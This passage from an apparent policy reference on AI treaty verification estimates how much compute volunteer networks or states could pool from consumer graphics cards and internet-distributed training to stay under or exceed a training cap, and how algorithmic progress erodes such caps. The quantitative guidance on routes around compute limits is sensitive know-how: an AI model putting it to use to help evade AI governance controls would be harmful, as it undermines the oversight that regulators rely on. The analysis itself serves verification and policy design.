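Growth in the stock would slow more gradually. If every card lasts five years and earlier purchases grew by 35% a year, the stock would grow by 31% in the first year of the slump, 28% in the second and 26% in the third. A few years of weak gaming card sales would therefore make only a modest difference to the crossing date. Peddie forecasts a milder decline for PC graphics processors as a whole, including those built into CPUs, with total shipments falling by only 1% a year to 2029.

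### How a treaty would change the trend

These trends come from a market in which companies can build as many AI chips as they can sell. A treaty would change that, and it could either increase or reduce the amount of uncovered hardware.

If AI companies bought far fewer chips, chipmakers would have less money to develop better ones. Data-center products have brought in more than 80% of Nvidia's revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and gaming cards share much of their design with AI chips. Consumer cards might therefore improve more slowly, but only after a few years, because makers have already designed the cards they will sell over the next couple of years.

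How much revenue would disappear depends on the treaty. A cap on training does not stop companies from buying chips to run the models they already have. The Scher draft would go further, since its governing council could limit how many AI chips manufacturers make in a year. Even then, consumer chips would probably keep improving. The price-performance of graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, when gamers paid for much more of their development than they do now. At that pace, growth would be about 32% a year. It could be slower if chip manufacturing has become harder to improve.

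A freeze would also free factories and memory for other products. By Epoch AI's figures, buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents of AI chips in 2025. On the assumptions behind the starting stock, new desktop graphics cards added between 1.5 and 5 million. If a quarter of the capacity that went into AI chips in 2025 switched to gaming cards, and the same amount of silicon gave the same total speed in either product, cards would add about 3 million more H100-equivalents a year, roughly doubling what they add now. The increase alone would equal about 12% of the uncovered stock each year.

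Gamers would have to buy all those cards, and Peddie points out that a graphics card competes with everything else a household buys. Still, a glut of memory chips would cut prices, and people who put off an upgrade in 2026 might buy then. The slump forecast for 2027 and 2028 would probably turn into a boom. The boom would last a few years at most, because a one-time move of factory space raises yearly production only once.

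Chipmakers might also sell stronger chips as consumer goods. Nvidia has already designed a chip around legal limits, cutting down the H20 so that it could sell it to China under American export rules. Buyers spent about $4.4 billion on the H20 in the first quarter of 2025, although it delivered only about a third of the H100's speed per dollar. A chipmaker that had lost most of its data-center customers would have a strong reason to put as much AI speed as the rules allowed into gaming cards and laptops.

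If a treaty exempted every product sold as a gaming card, makers could raise the uncovered stock much faster than the historical trend. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that consumer and AI computing may become harder to separate even without such a push by makers. The Scher draft leaves less room for such growth because its cluster threshold counts total capacity, whatever the product is called. The world's uncovered stock would still grow if makers sold strong cards to more people.

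### Slow, middle and fast growth

The evidence supports three growth rates for the uncovered stock. The last column starts from the middle estimate of 27 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

| Scenario | What happens | Growth a year | Doubling time | Stock at the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Spending is flat, and price-performance improves at half its usual pace because less AI money pays for development | 1.15 | 5.0 years | 110 million |
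| Middle | Spending is flat, and price-performance follows the long-run trend for graphics chips | 1.3 | 2.6 years | 370 million |
| Fast | Spending rises about 10% a year while price-performance improves by 35%, or makers sell AI-grade chips as consumer goods | 1.5 | 1.7 years | 1.6 billion |

The middle rate is the safest default. It is close to the long-run trend and a little above the 1.23 implied by the forecast for graphics cards. The slow rate accounts for the loss of AI revenue, and the stock still quadruples in ten years. The fast rate matches what AI chips achieved between 2023 and 2025, but consumer hardware hasn't grown that fast on its own.

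The high estimate of today's stock is seven times the low one. It takes a little over seven years for the difference between the slow and fast growth rates to affect the projected total more than that gap does.

Growth may not be steady. A treaty could first increase the supply of cheap cards in shops and later slow chip development. Three years at the fast rate followed by seven at the slow rate would multiply the stock by about nine, compared with fourteen for ten years at the middle rate. But most of the ninefold growth would come early, when the cap was new.

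## Estimating how much of that compute one developer could use

If every uncovered machine trained a single model at full speed for 100 days, they would do about 2.3 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 200 times what GPT-6 Astra took. No developer could come close to that. The usable fraction in the formula is the share of that total one developer could reach. It is the product of four multipliers: the share of the hardware a developer can gather, the share of that hardware with enough memory, the share of its top speed that it reaches in training, and the share of the work not lost to slow connections. Running time is also limited, but it enters the formula separately.

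There is no standard value for the usable fraction. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call for future work to estimate precisely how much computing power people could pool from consumer cards. The values below are rough estimates based on a handful of real projects. They cover two kinds of developer, a network of volunteers and a state that buys gaming cards.

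### The share one developer could gather

The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, peaked in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it was about as fast as 2,500 H100s. Volunteers contributed about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million CPUs. Kryś and colleagues calculate that the graphics cards supplied about 94% of the speed.

A network of that size today would have about 0.01% of the world's uncovered stock. If the stock has grown by a factor of 1.3 a year since 2020, Folding@home had about 0.05% of it then. These two figures give a range for the share a very successful volunteer network could have.

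Networks that train AI models have been far smaller. The startup Pluralis Research ran one from May to June 2026, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes it in detail. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could join, but the company admitted only about 60 outside machines at a time. Together with the company's own machines, these were about as fast as 40 H100s. People at 612 internet addresses tried to join and 208 got in, so demand exceeded the places available. But 612 is only about 0.2% of the number of graphics cards in Folding@home.

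A state could buy its hardware instead of asking for it. The main published forecast is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It dates from around 2024, since it treats GPT-5 and the American budget for 2025 as still to come. IAPS simulated Chinese buyers who collect as many high-end gaming cards as they can until 2035, in three scenarios:

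- In the baseline, they import cards legally but hold back enough to avoid provoking stricter American controls.
- With massive investment, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because the United States would react, and uses it as an upper bound.
- With better enforcement, they have less access to the market and get some of their cards illegally.

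IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards in ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number to about a third. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips and gave three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar. IAPS expected the stockpile to be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly, and to match the compute it forecast for GPT-5 within five years. But the stockpile would have at most about a fifth of the computing power IAPS forecast for China's own AI chips.

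Parts of this forecast are out of date. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it was a poor reference point, and Astra took almost 50 times as much compute as GPT-4. Chinese buyers also found better chips than gaming cards. According to the Center for a New American Security's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), smugglers may have brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. IAPS had warned that smuggling and Chinese-made chips would reduce the incentive to collect gaming cards. A treaty that cut off the supply of AI chips would restore that incentive, so the forecast may fit a world with such a treaty better than it fits 2026.

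The estimate of the stock assumes that 100 high-end cards equal 33 H100s. At that rate, three million cards equal about a million H100s, or 4% of today's uncovered stock. Buying 30,000 cards in a slow first year would give 0.04%. The middle of the range, 0.4%, is about 330,000 cards.

A much larger share would be hard to buy. Epoch AI values the hardware and buildings that run Bitcoin at about $30 billion, which shows how much money a scattered network can attract. That sum would buy around 10 million high-end cards at $3,000 each, equal to more than a fifth of the desktop cards that manufacturers shipped in 2025.

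The state's stockpile is uncovered only if the treaty exempts gaming cards, which the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues does not.

### How long a run can last

The calculations so far have assumed 100 days, a common length for a large training run. Pluralis trained for 40 days. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

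The formula's growth rates lead to almost the same limit. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting later leaves less time to train but lets the developer use faster hardware and better algorithms. If hardware improves by a factor of g a year and algorithms by a factor of a, the best run length is 1/(ln g + ln a) years. With g = 1.3 and a = 3, that is 8.8 months.

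If a treaty stopped algorithms from improving, the best length for a training run would be 1/ln 1.3, or 3.8 years. A patient developer might then run the same machines for years, using up to 14 times the compute of a 100-day run. Few volunteer networks could last that long. In the Pluralis run, outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in about five weeks, so the average stay was about three days.

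A reasonable range is 40 to 270 days, which multiplies the compute of a 100-day run by between 0.4 and 2.7.

### Memory

A model has to fit in the memory of the machines that train it. In the simplest way of sharing the work, every participant holds a complete copy. A model with 72 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, takes 144 GB, not counting the other data that training keeps in memory. That is more than four times the memory of an RTX 5090.

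Pluralis got around this by dividing its 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven parts, so that each machine held only one. A card still needed at least 24 GB of memory to join, which excludes nearly all laptops and phones, and most gaming cards. The RTX 4090 and 5090 made up only 55% of the machines, though Avraham and colleagues describe the contributors' hardware as mostly consumer cards. The other machines used workstation cards and the L40S, a data-center card. The share of gaming cards fell during the run, to about 40% by late June.

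Laptops, other PCs and phones make up about 12 million of the 27 million H100-equivalents in the uncovered stock. Desktop cards make up another 11 million, and cards with at least 24 GB might account for 10% to 30% of that, which is a guess because shipment figures don't separate cards by memory. The usable part of the uncovered stock is between 15% and 23% if a treaty exempts older accelerators, and between 5% and 14% if it doesn't. The multiplier for a volunteer network is therefore about 0.1, with a range from 0.05 to 0.25.

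If developers learn to divide models into smaller parts, they could also use cheaper cards, and the multiplier would rise even if nobody bought a new machine.

A state can buy cards with enough memory, but it loses some performance because that memory is slower than in data-center chips. IAPS judged the practical problems of using gaming cards, such as driver software and physical shape, to be manageable with a lot of engineering. It expected the cards to have somewhat lower throughput because their arithmetic and memory are slower. A multiplier between 0.5 and 1 seems fair for the slower memory.

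IAPS also expected data-center chips to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. The stock estimate already includes the 2025 gap, because it counts a high-end card as a third of an H100. If the gap widened to five times, the training speed of gaming cards relative to data-center chips would fall by about 5% a year.

### Utilization

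Chips spend part of training waiting for data, so they never reach their theoretical speed. The usual measure is the number of operations needed to train the model, divided by the number the chips could have done in the same time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes 30% for a very large run in data centers, and Scher and colleagues assume 50%.

Avraham and colleagues measured their whole network running at 24% of its theoretical speed. The parts of the model on the company's own machines reached 36% to 39%, while the parts that volunteers helped to run reached only 19% to 22%. Some of the loss came from spare capacity that the company deliberately kept in the volunteers' parts so that departures wouldn't slow the run. Forty days at 24% comes to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the 3.1 × 10^22 that Avraham and colleagues report for the run.

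A multiplier of 0.2 to 0.3 is therefore well supported for volunteers. A state with its own facilities could probably reach 0.2 to 0.5.

### Slow connections

When each machine holds a copy of the model, the machines normally exchange results after every training step. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years this way at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

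Researchers have largely solved this by letting each copy train alone for many steps between exchanges and by compressing what the copies send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet this way. Each copy trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results compressed more than 146-fold. The machines were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1, a model the company Prime Intellect had trained over the internet earlier.

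The bigger problem is that copies drift apart while they train alone, so the combined model learns less from the same compute. Charles, Teston and colleagues measured this at Google in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They trained models of different sizes with one, two, four and eight copies that synchronized every 30 steps, and compared them with ordinary training on the same amount of text. With eight copies, the error in predicting text was 3.9% higher for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did slightly better than with ordinary training.

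Epoch AI converts these results into compute. Going from one copy to eight has the same effect as training with 1.5 times less compute. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the loss for N copies is a factor of 1.5^(log₈ N):

| Separate copies | Compute needed for the same result |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 64 | 2.3 times |
| 10,000 | 6 times |
| 280,000 (one for each graphics card in Folding@home) | 11.5 times |

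The experiments stopped at eight copies, so the figure for 10,000 is an extrapolation by a factor of more than 1,000, and Epoch AI itself calls it naive. The figure may be too high for large models, because the penalty shrank as the models grew. But nobody has shown that thousands of copies can train one model together.

There can also be far fewer copies of a model than machines, because each copy can be divided among several machines. Pluralis had about 15 copies of each part of its model, which implies a loss of about 1.7 times under the rule. Dividing a model requires machines to constantly send each other intermediate results. Uncompressed, each piece of text would have produced 671 megabits at every boundary between two parts. Sending that at 200 megabits per second takes more than three seconds, while a volunteer's card needed about 0.3 seconds for the computation. Pluralis compressed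 these results by a factor of 100.

The finished model's error was close to that of a comparison run in a data center. The comparison is limited because the data-center run used the same compression and stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. It shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression affected the error.

Good connections nearly remove the loss. Epoch AI designed a network linking 23 large data centers along 4,800 km of dedicated fiber-optic cable, and found that exchanging data between them would lengthen training by at most 5%. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

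For volunteers on the internet, the multiplier could range from 0.08, if every card holds a separate copy, to 0.6, if there are about 15 copies. For a state with a modest number of well-connected sites, it is more likely to be between 0.5 and 0.95.

### Multiplying the discounts

The table gives a middle value for each multiplier, with its range in brackets.

| | Volunteer network | State with a stockpile of gaming cards |
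|---|---|---|
| Share of the uncovered stock | 0.0002 (0.0001–0.0005) | 0.004 (0.0004–0.04) |
| Memory | 0.1 (0.05–0.25) | 0.7 (0.5–1) |
| Utilization | 0.25 (0.2–0.3) | 0.3 (0.2–0.5) |
| Slow connections | 0.2 (0.08–0.6) | 0.7 (0.5–0.95) |
| **Usable fraction** | **0.000001** | **0.0006** |
| Largest run in 100 days | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The volunteer network could perform about a fifth of the 10^24 FLOP that the Scher draft allows. The state could perform about 140 times that cap, or about 14% of Astra's total.

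The multipliers are unlikely to all be at the bottom of their ranges at once, or all at the top. If the errors are independent and running time varies between 40 and 270 days, the volunteer figure is uncertain by a factor of about six in either direction, and the state's figure by a factor of about 13. Most of the uncertainty in the state's figure comes from the number of cards it could buy.

Errors in the estimate of the world's total stock have little effect on the estimated size of a run, because the formula divides a known or assumed number of machines by the stock to get the share, then multiplies by the stock again. If the true stock were twice as large, Folding@home's share of it would be half as large, and the size of the run would stay the same. The stock does matter for later years, when the formula assumes that a developer's hardware grows as fast as everyone's.

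At its peak speed, Folding@home could do 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The same discounts, with the middle multipliers for memory, utilization and connections, reduce this to about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap in the Scher draft, or to about 4 × 10^23 if Folding@home's figure already allows for imperfect utilization. Kryś and colleagues caution that training is very different from simulating proteins, so the speed doesn't carry over directly.

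### What people have trained over the internet

In a December 2025 review, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained from scratch over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as Grok 4. But the compute used by such projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020.

Growth seems to have slowed in 2026. Another year of 20-fold growth would have taken the record to about 10^25 FLOP, but the largest internet run with a detailed technical report, Lidin and colleagues' run from March, took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That estimate assumes roughly six operations per parameter for each of the 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, used in training. It is within the range Epoch AI gave for 2025, and about 2,000 times less than Astra. The model scored about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from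 2023 that had nearly twice as much training text. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

There may be a larger run. *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, published by TAO Daily, a site for fans of the cryptocurrency network Bittensor, reports a training run over the internet for a model with 100 billion parameters. Total compute also depends on the amount of training text, so a bigger model isn't necessarily a bigger run. A model of that size would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, 15 times as many as Lidin and colleagues used.

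Plans in this field are often more ambitious than the results. In April, the next goal for the section of the Bittensor network that Lidin and colleagues used was a model with a trillion parameters, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). In August, a 70-day competition there produced a model with 10 billion parameters, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

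The record run did not use uncovered hardware either. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-center chips that are together faster than 16 H100s, so the Scher draft would have required every participant to register. The best evidence about uncovered hardware is the smaller Pluralis run, which used about 3% of the compute that the draft allows. To reach the cap in 100 days at the same utilization, Pluralis would have needed about 12 times as much hardware.

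### Whether the trend threatens a cap

Jaime Sevilla, who wrote the Epoch AI review, thinks that training at the scale of the largest models is probably feasible over the internet. INTELLECT-1 used only two bandwidth-saving methods. Sevilla estimates that with stronger compression, the same connections could support a model eight times as large. The ideal amount of training text grows in proportion to a model's size, so training the larger model would take 64 times as much compute. Overlapping more of the communication with computation could add another factor of four. Together, these gains would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, up from INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22.

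Sevilla doubts that anyone will gather enough hardware this decade. The big AI companies can build their own data centers, which are more efficient, so internet training will probably remain the work of small companies. Kryś and colleagues count about $145 million raised by the most prominent of these startups by mid-2025, enough to buy about 4,600 H100s. Judging by Folding@home and Bitcoin, Sevilla thinks internet runs could grow between 50-fold and 5,000-fold, and that the current pace could last three to six years. That seems too long, because at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase takes only 2.8 years.

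*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites Sevilla's review as evidence that governments could lose the ability to limit AI. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that better methods will let large training runs continue on small, untracked sets of chips, and thinks this would be hard to reverse.

Sevilla and Barnett disagree less than it seems. Sevilla asks whether internet training will catch up with the largest models, which keep growing, while Barnett has in mind a fixed cap like the one in the Scher draft. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP is tiny compared with Astra, but it is half of that cap. Sevilla accepts this and notes that internet training limits what governments can regulate if they watch only large data centers.

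How much the trend matters therefore depends heavily on where a treaty sets its cap. To reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a volunteer network would need only a few times more usable compute than its middle estimate. To reach 10^27 FLOP, the cap in the plans by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, it would need more than 4,000 times its middle estimate, and even the state would need seven times its own.

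## Adjusting for better training algorithms

GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Its June 2023 version scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to Epoch AI. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in April 2025, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, 27 times less, and scored 62%. The 10^24 FLOP cap in the Scher draft would have allowed that training run, under supervision.

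From GPT-4 to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, *a* in the formula, is almost five. This comparison somewhat favors the newer model, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers and so uses more compute per question. Even so, a fixed number of training FLOP clearly produces more capability every year.

The term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that much of the gain comes from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, even though they came out almost six years apart and tenfold progress a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Over those years, developers moved from raw web text to heavily filtered text and text written by other models, aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do well.

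### Catching up and moving the frontier

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to two different rates. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Frontier progress is how fast the best models would improve if nobody used more compute.

Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because it takes only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how good a model someone could have built in 2018 with a 2026 budget. Nobody trained such a model, so researchers train small models with old and new methods and extrapolate.

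Catch-up progress is probably faster than frontier progress, because followers know that the goal is reachable, can often read how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's output. A developer using uncovered hardware to match GPT-6 Astra benefits from catch-up progress. Someone trying to build a superintelligence with less compute than the cap has nobody to copy, so frontier progress is the better guide in that case.

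### Published estimates

The figure of three that this reference has used so far comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. The study covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. With updated data, the 95% interval for the yearly reduction runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

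Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, combines tests of different difficulty into one capability score. Its main method uses 12 of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute, then attributes the rest of the improvement over time to software. This gives a software improvement of sixfold a year.

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, first author of the treaty draft. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published his analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of 13 score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten tests, he picked out the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast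 the compute fell. The median rate across the levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. After allowing for the weaknesses of the method and for other research, he settled on 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

Ho surveyed all of these in February 2026. His best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year.

| Estimate | Method | Fall in compute per year | Range |
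|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model, pre-training only | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Statistical model fitted to Llama models | 6 | 2–50 across model families |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines through the most efficient models | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Ho, 2026 | Judgment after surveying the others | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

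The statistical models also have problems. One of Ho's papers assumed that every company has equally good software at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the result a lot, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

The cost of running models gives a partial check. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year between 2024 and 2025. The fall was about threefold a year after counting only models that anyone can host, to reduce the effect of competition, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this agrees closely with Epoch AI's older estimate and with a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks,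 because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of using models, while Epoch AI's estimate concerns training. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell much faster for strong models than for weak ones, 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. If training costs behave the same way, the compute needed to match a model like Astra could fall faster than the averages suggest.

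### The dispute over Scher's estimate

Scher called his analysis quick and asked for criticism. One critic suspected that the result depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher recalculated without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The critic withdrew the claim, but still thought it was a bad sign that removing two models lowered the average so much.

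The critic was also troubled by how widely the estimates varied. Depending on the score level and on which compute estimates Scher trusted, the yearly rate ranged from 1.15-fold to tens of thousands-fold. The level at a score of 45 gave about 30,000-fold, partly because Grok 3 came out about a week before Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute. Algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25-fold. Ho gives a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the compute, which would imply 244 million-fold progress a year.

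Errors in the data also raise the estimate more than they lower it. The method keeps only the model with the least compute at each level, which usually excludes compute figures that are far too high but lets those that are far too low set the trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an estimate of 200-fold a year because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but said nearly all the reasonable ways of calculating it still gave results well above three.

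Two other objections concern what the tests measure. The first is that newer models look better than they are, because developers tune them to popular tests and some test questions leak into the training data. Scher accepted this as a real limitation. The second is that reasoning models shift compute from training to use. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute matches an older one only by reasoning much longer about each question, the extra compute in use offsets part of the saving. Scher replied that reasoning is a better method, as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) was in its time. He added that the cost per task is usually small, and cited a study in which a model wrote working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic thought the cost of use matters for the harder tasks that models are only now becoming able to do.

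Scher's point holds for someone who cheats on a treaty to get one dangerous result and has the money for it. It holds less well for someone who wants to run millions of copies, because that would itself take a lot of hardware.

By the end the two mostly agreed. The critic accepted that three is too low for catch-up, and predicted a fall that works out to about 13-fold over the following year.

### How the forecasts turned out

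Scher and the critic each turned their views into a forecast for 29 September 2026. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released exactly one year earlier, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index. Scher predicted that a model trained with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP would score 65 by the deadline, with an 80% range from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with a range from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

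Nobody can settle the forecasts as worded, because Artificial Analysis changed its index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 replaced three of the ten tests with harder ones, after which the best model scored 51. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp now scores 32.9, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, which republishes the index's data. A fair substitute is to ask how much compute it took to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

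Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B A3B matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp within five months. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the Qwen model a score of 37. Epoch AI's separate capability index scores both models at 144, according to its pages *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* and *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*.

The new model's training compute is harder to estimate. It uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. NVIDIA trained a model of similar design on 25 trillion tokens, which at six operations per active parameter per token is about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Alibaba's previous-generation model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the new model's compute is between these two figures, Alibaba needed five to eight times less compute than DeepSeek.

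Five- to eightfold is inside both 80% ranges and above both central guesses. It is a minimum for the year if the estimate of Alibaba's compute is about right, because someone may have done the same with less by September. It is hard to reconcile with threefold, but it doesn't confirm 20-fold.

The two models in the test case are also some way behind the best models. They score 144 on Epoch AI's index, while Astra scores 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Nobody has yet had time to show how quickly the compute needed to reach Astra's level will fall.

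### What one gaming card can run

In 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The data end in August 2025, but the pattern seems to have continued. By April 2026 Qwen3.5 27B, small enough to run on a good laptop when compressed, matched GPT-5 at its medium setting, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In August a successor, also with 27 billion parameters, scored within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion (Willison 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

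Small models are weaker than these scores suggest. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Qwen3.5 27B also does much worse than GPT-5 on factual knowledge, scoring −42 to GPT-5's −10 on a test of whether models know facts or make them up.

These findings concern running a model, and training one takes far more compute. An RTX 5090 can run Qwen3-30B-A3B, but training it on that card, at a third of an H100's speed, would take about 76 years nonstop. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the Scher draft leaves unregistered, would need about 570 days at full speed. Alibaba trained the model in far less time by using far more hardware.

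The lag therefore doesn't show when people will train such models at home. It means that models as good as last year's best are already on private computers, which no register of chips would cover. The lag also depends on companies with big clusters continuing to release small models, and some of those releases would break a strict cap. Qwen3.5 27B uses all its parameters for every token, so training it on 25 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit in the Scher draft.

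### How much progress a freeze would stop

All these estimates come from years when companies used more compute every year and published many of their methods. A treaty would end that growth in compute and might also end the publishing.

Much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from a few old inventions that help more as training runs get bigger, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, at several sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives more than 20,000 times. Most of the gain came from two ideas, the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on.

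Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured gains would have been much smaller without growth in FLOP. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed. A cap that held every legal run at 10^24 FLOP would remove the part of algorithmic progress that depends on scale. There is little evidence for how large that part is, since the transformer experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the figure for 10^23 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

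A cap could also slow research directly, because researchers need compute to test ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the total FLOP and hardware speed used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if no researcher could use more compute than GPT-2 took to train, or more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

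The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in 42 minutes. A quarter of the innovations took almost no FLOP, though some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a way of splitting a large model's training across many chips, needed the speed of about 50 H100s. The Scher draft's threshold is 16 H100s, twice Barnett's limit, so at least half of the list would have been possible without inspectors knowing.

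The study probably understates the compute that researchers used, because papers rarely report failed experiments and the companies with the largest budgets publish little. It also doesn't cover post-training. On the other hand, researchers short of compute would use it more carefully and might turn to ideas that suit small runs, the kind of ideas a developer on uncovered hardware needs.

The study also counts a small trick and a breakthrough as one innovation each. A University of Chicago team reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and reached a less worrying conclusion, that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The two findings can both be right, because a cap might leave most ideas alone and block the few that matter most, or at least delay proof that they work. The compute behind new innovations is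 also rising, about 2.5-fold a year in Barnett's data. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a strict cap would stop far more innovations than in the past. Part of the rise may only reflect that researchers have more chips to use.

Barnett thinks slowing progress would also require legal limits on research. The Scher draft includes such limits, but nobody has good evidence on how well they would work. Algorithms are harder to inspect than chips because an algorithm can be a page of text. Research would slow if the large companies stopped doing it, since they employ most of the people and own most of the chips, but methods that are already public would remain available.

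Old models would also keep getting better. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that Scher cites that until late 2025 the company was still building on the pre-trained model it had used for GPT-4o in April 2024. Scher argues that nobody can put an upper limit on what today's models could do, because developers replace each model before anyone has explored it fully. He thinks existing models could plausibly automate almost all of today's AI research after a few years of work by thousands of teams, with no new pre-training. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would block the improvements that need the most compute, but not better prompts or better software around a model, which need no training.

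### Learning from existing models

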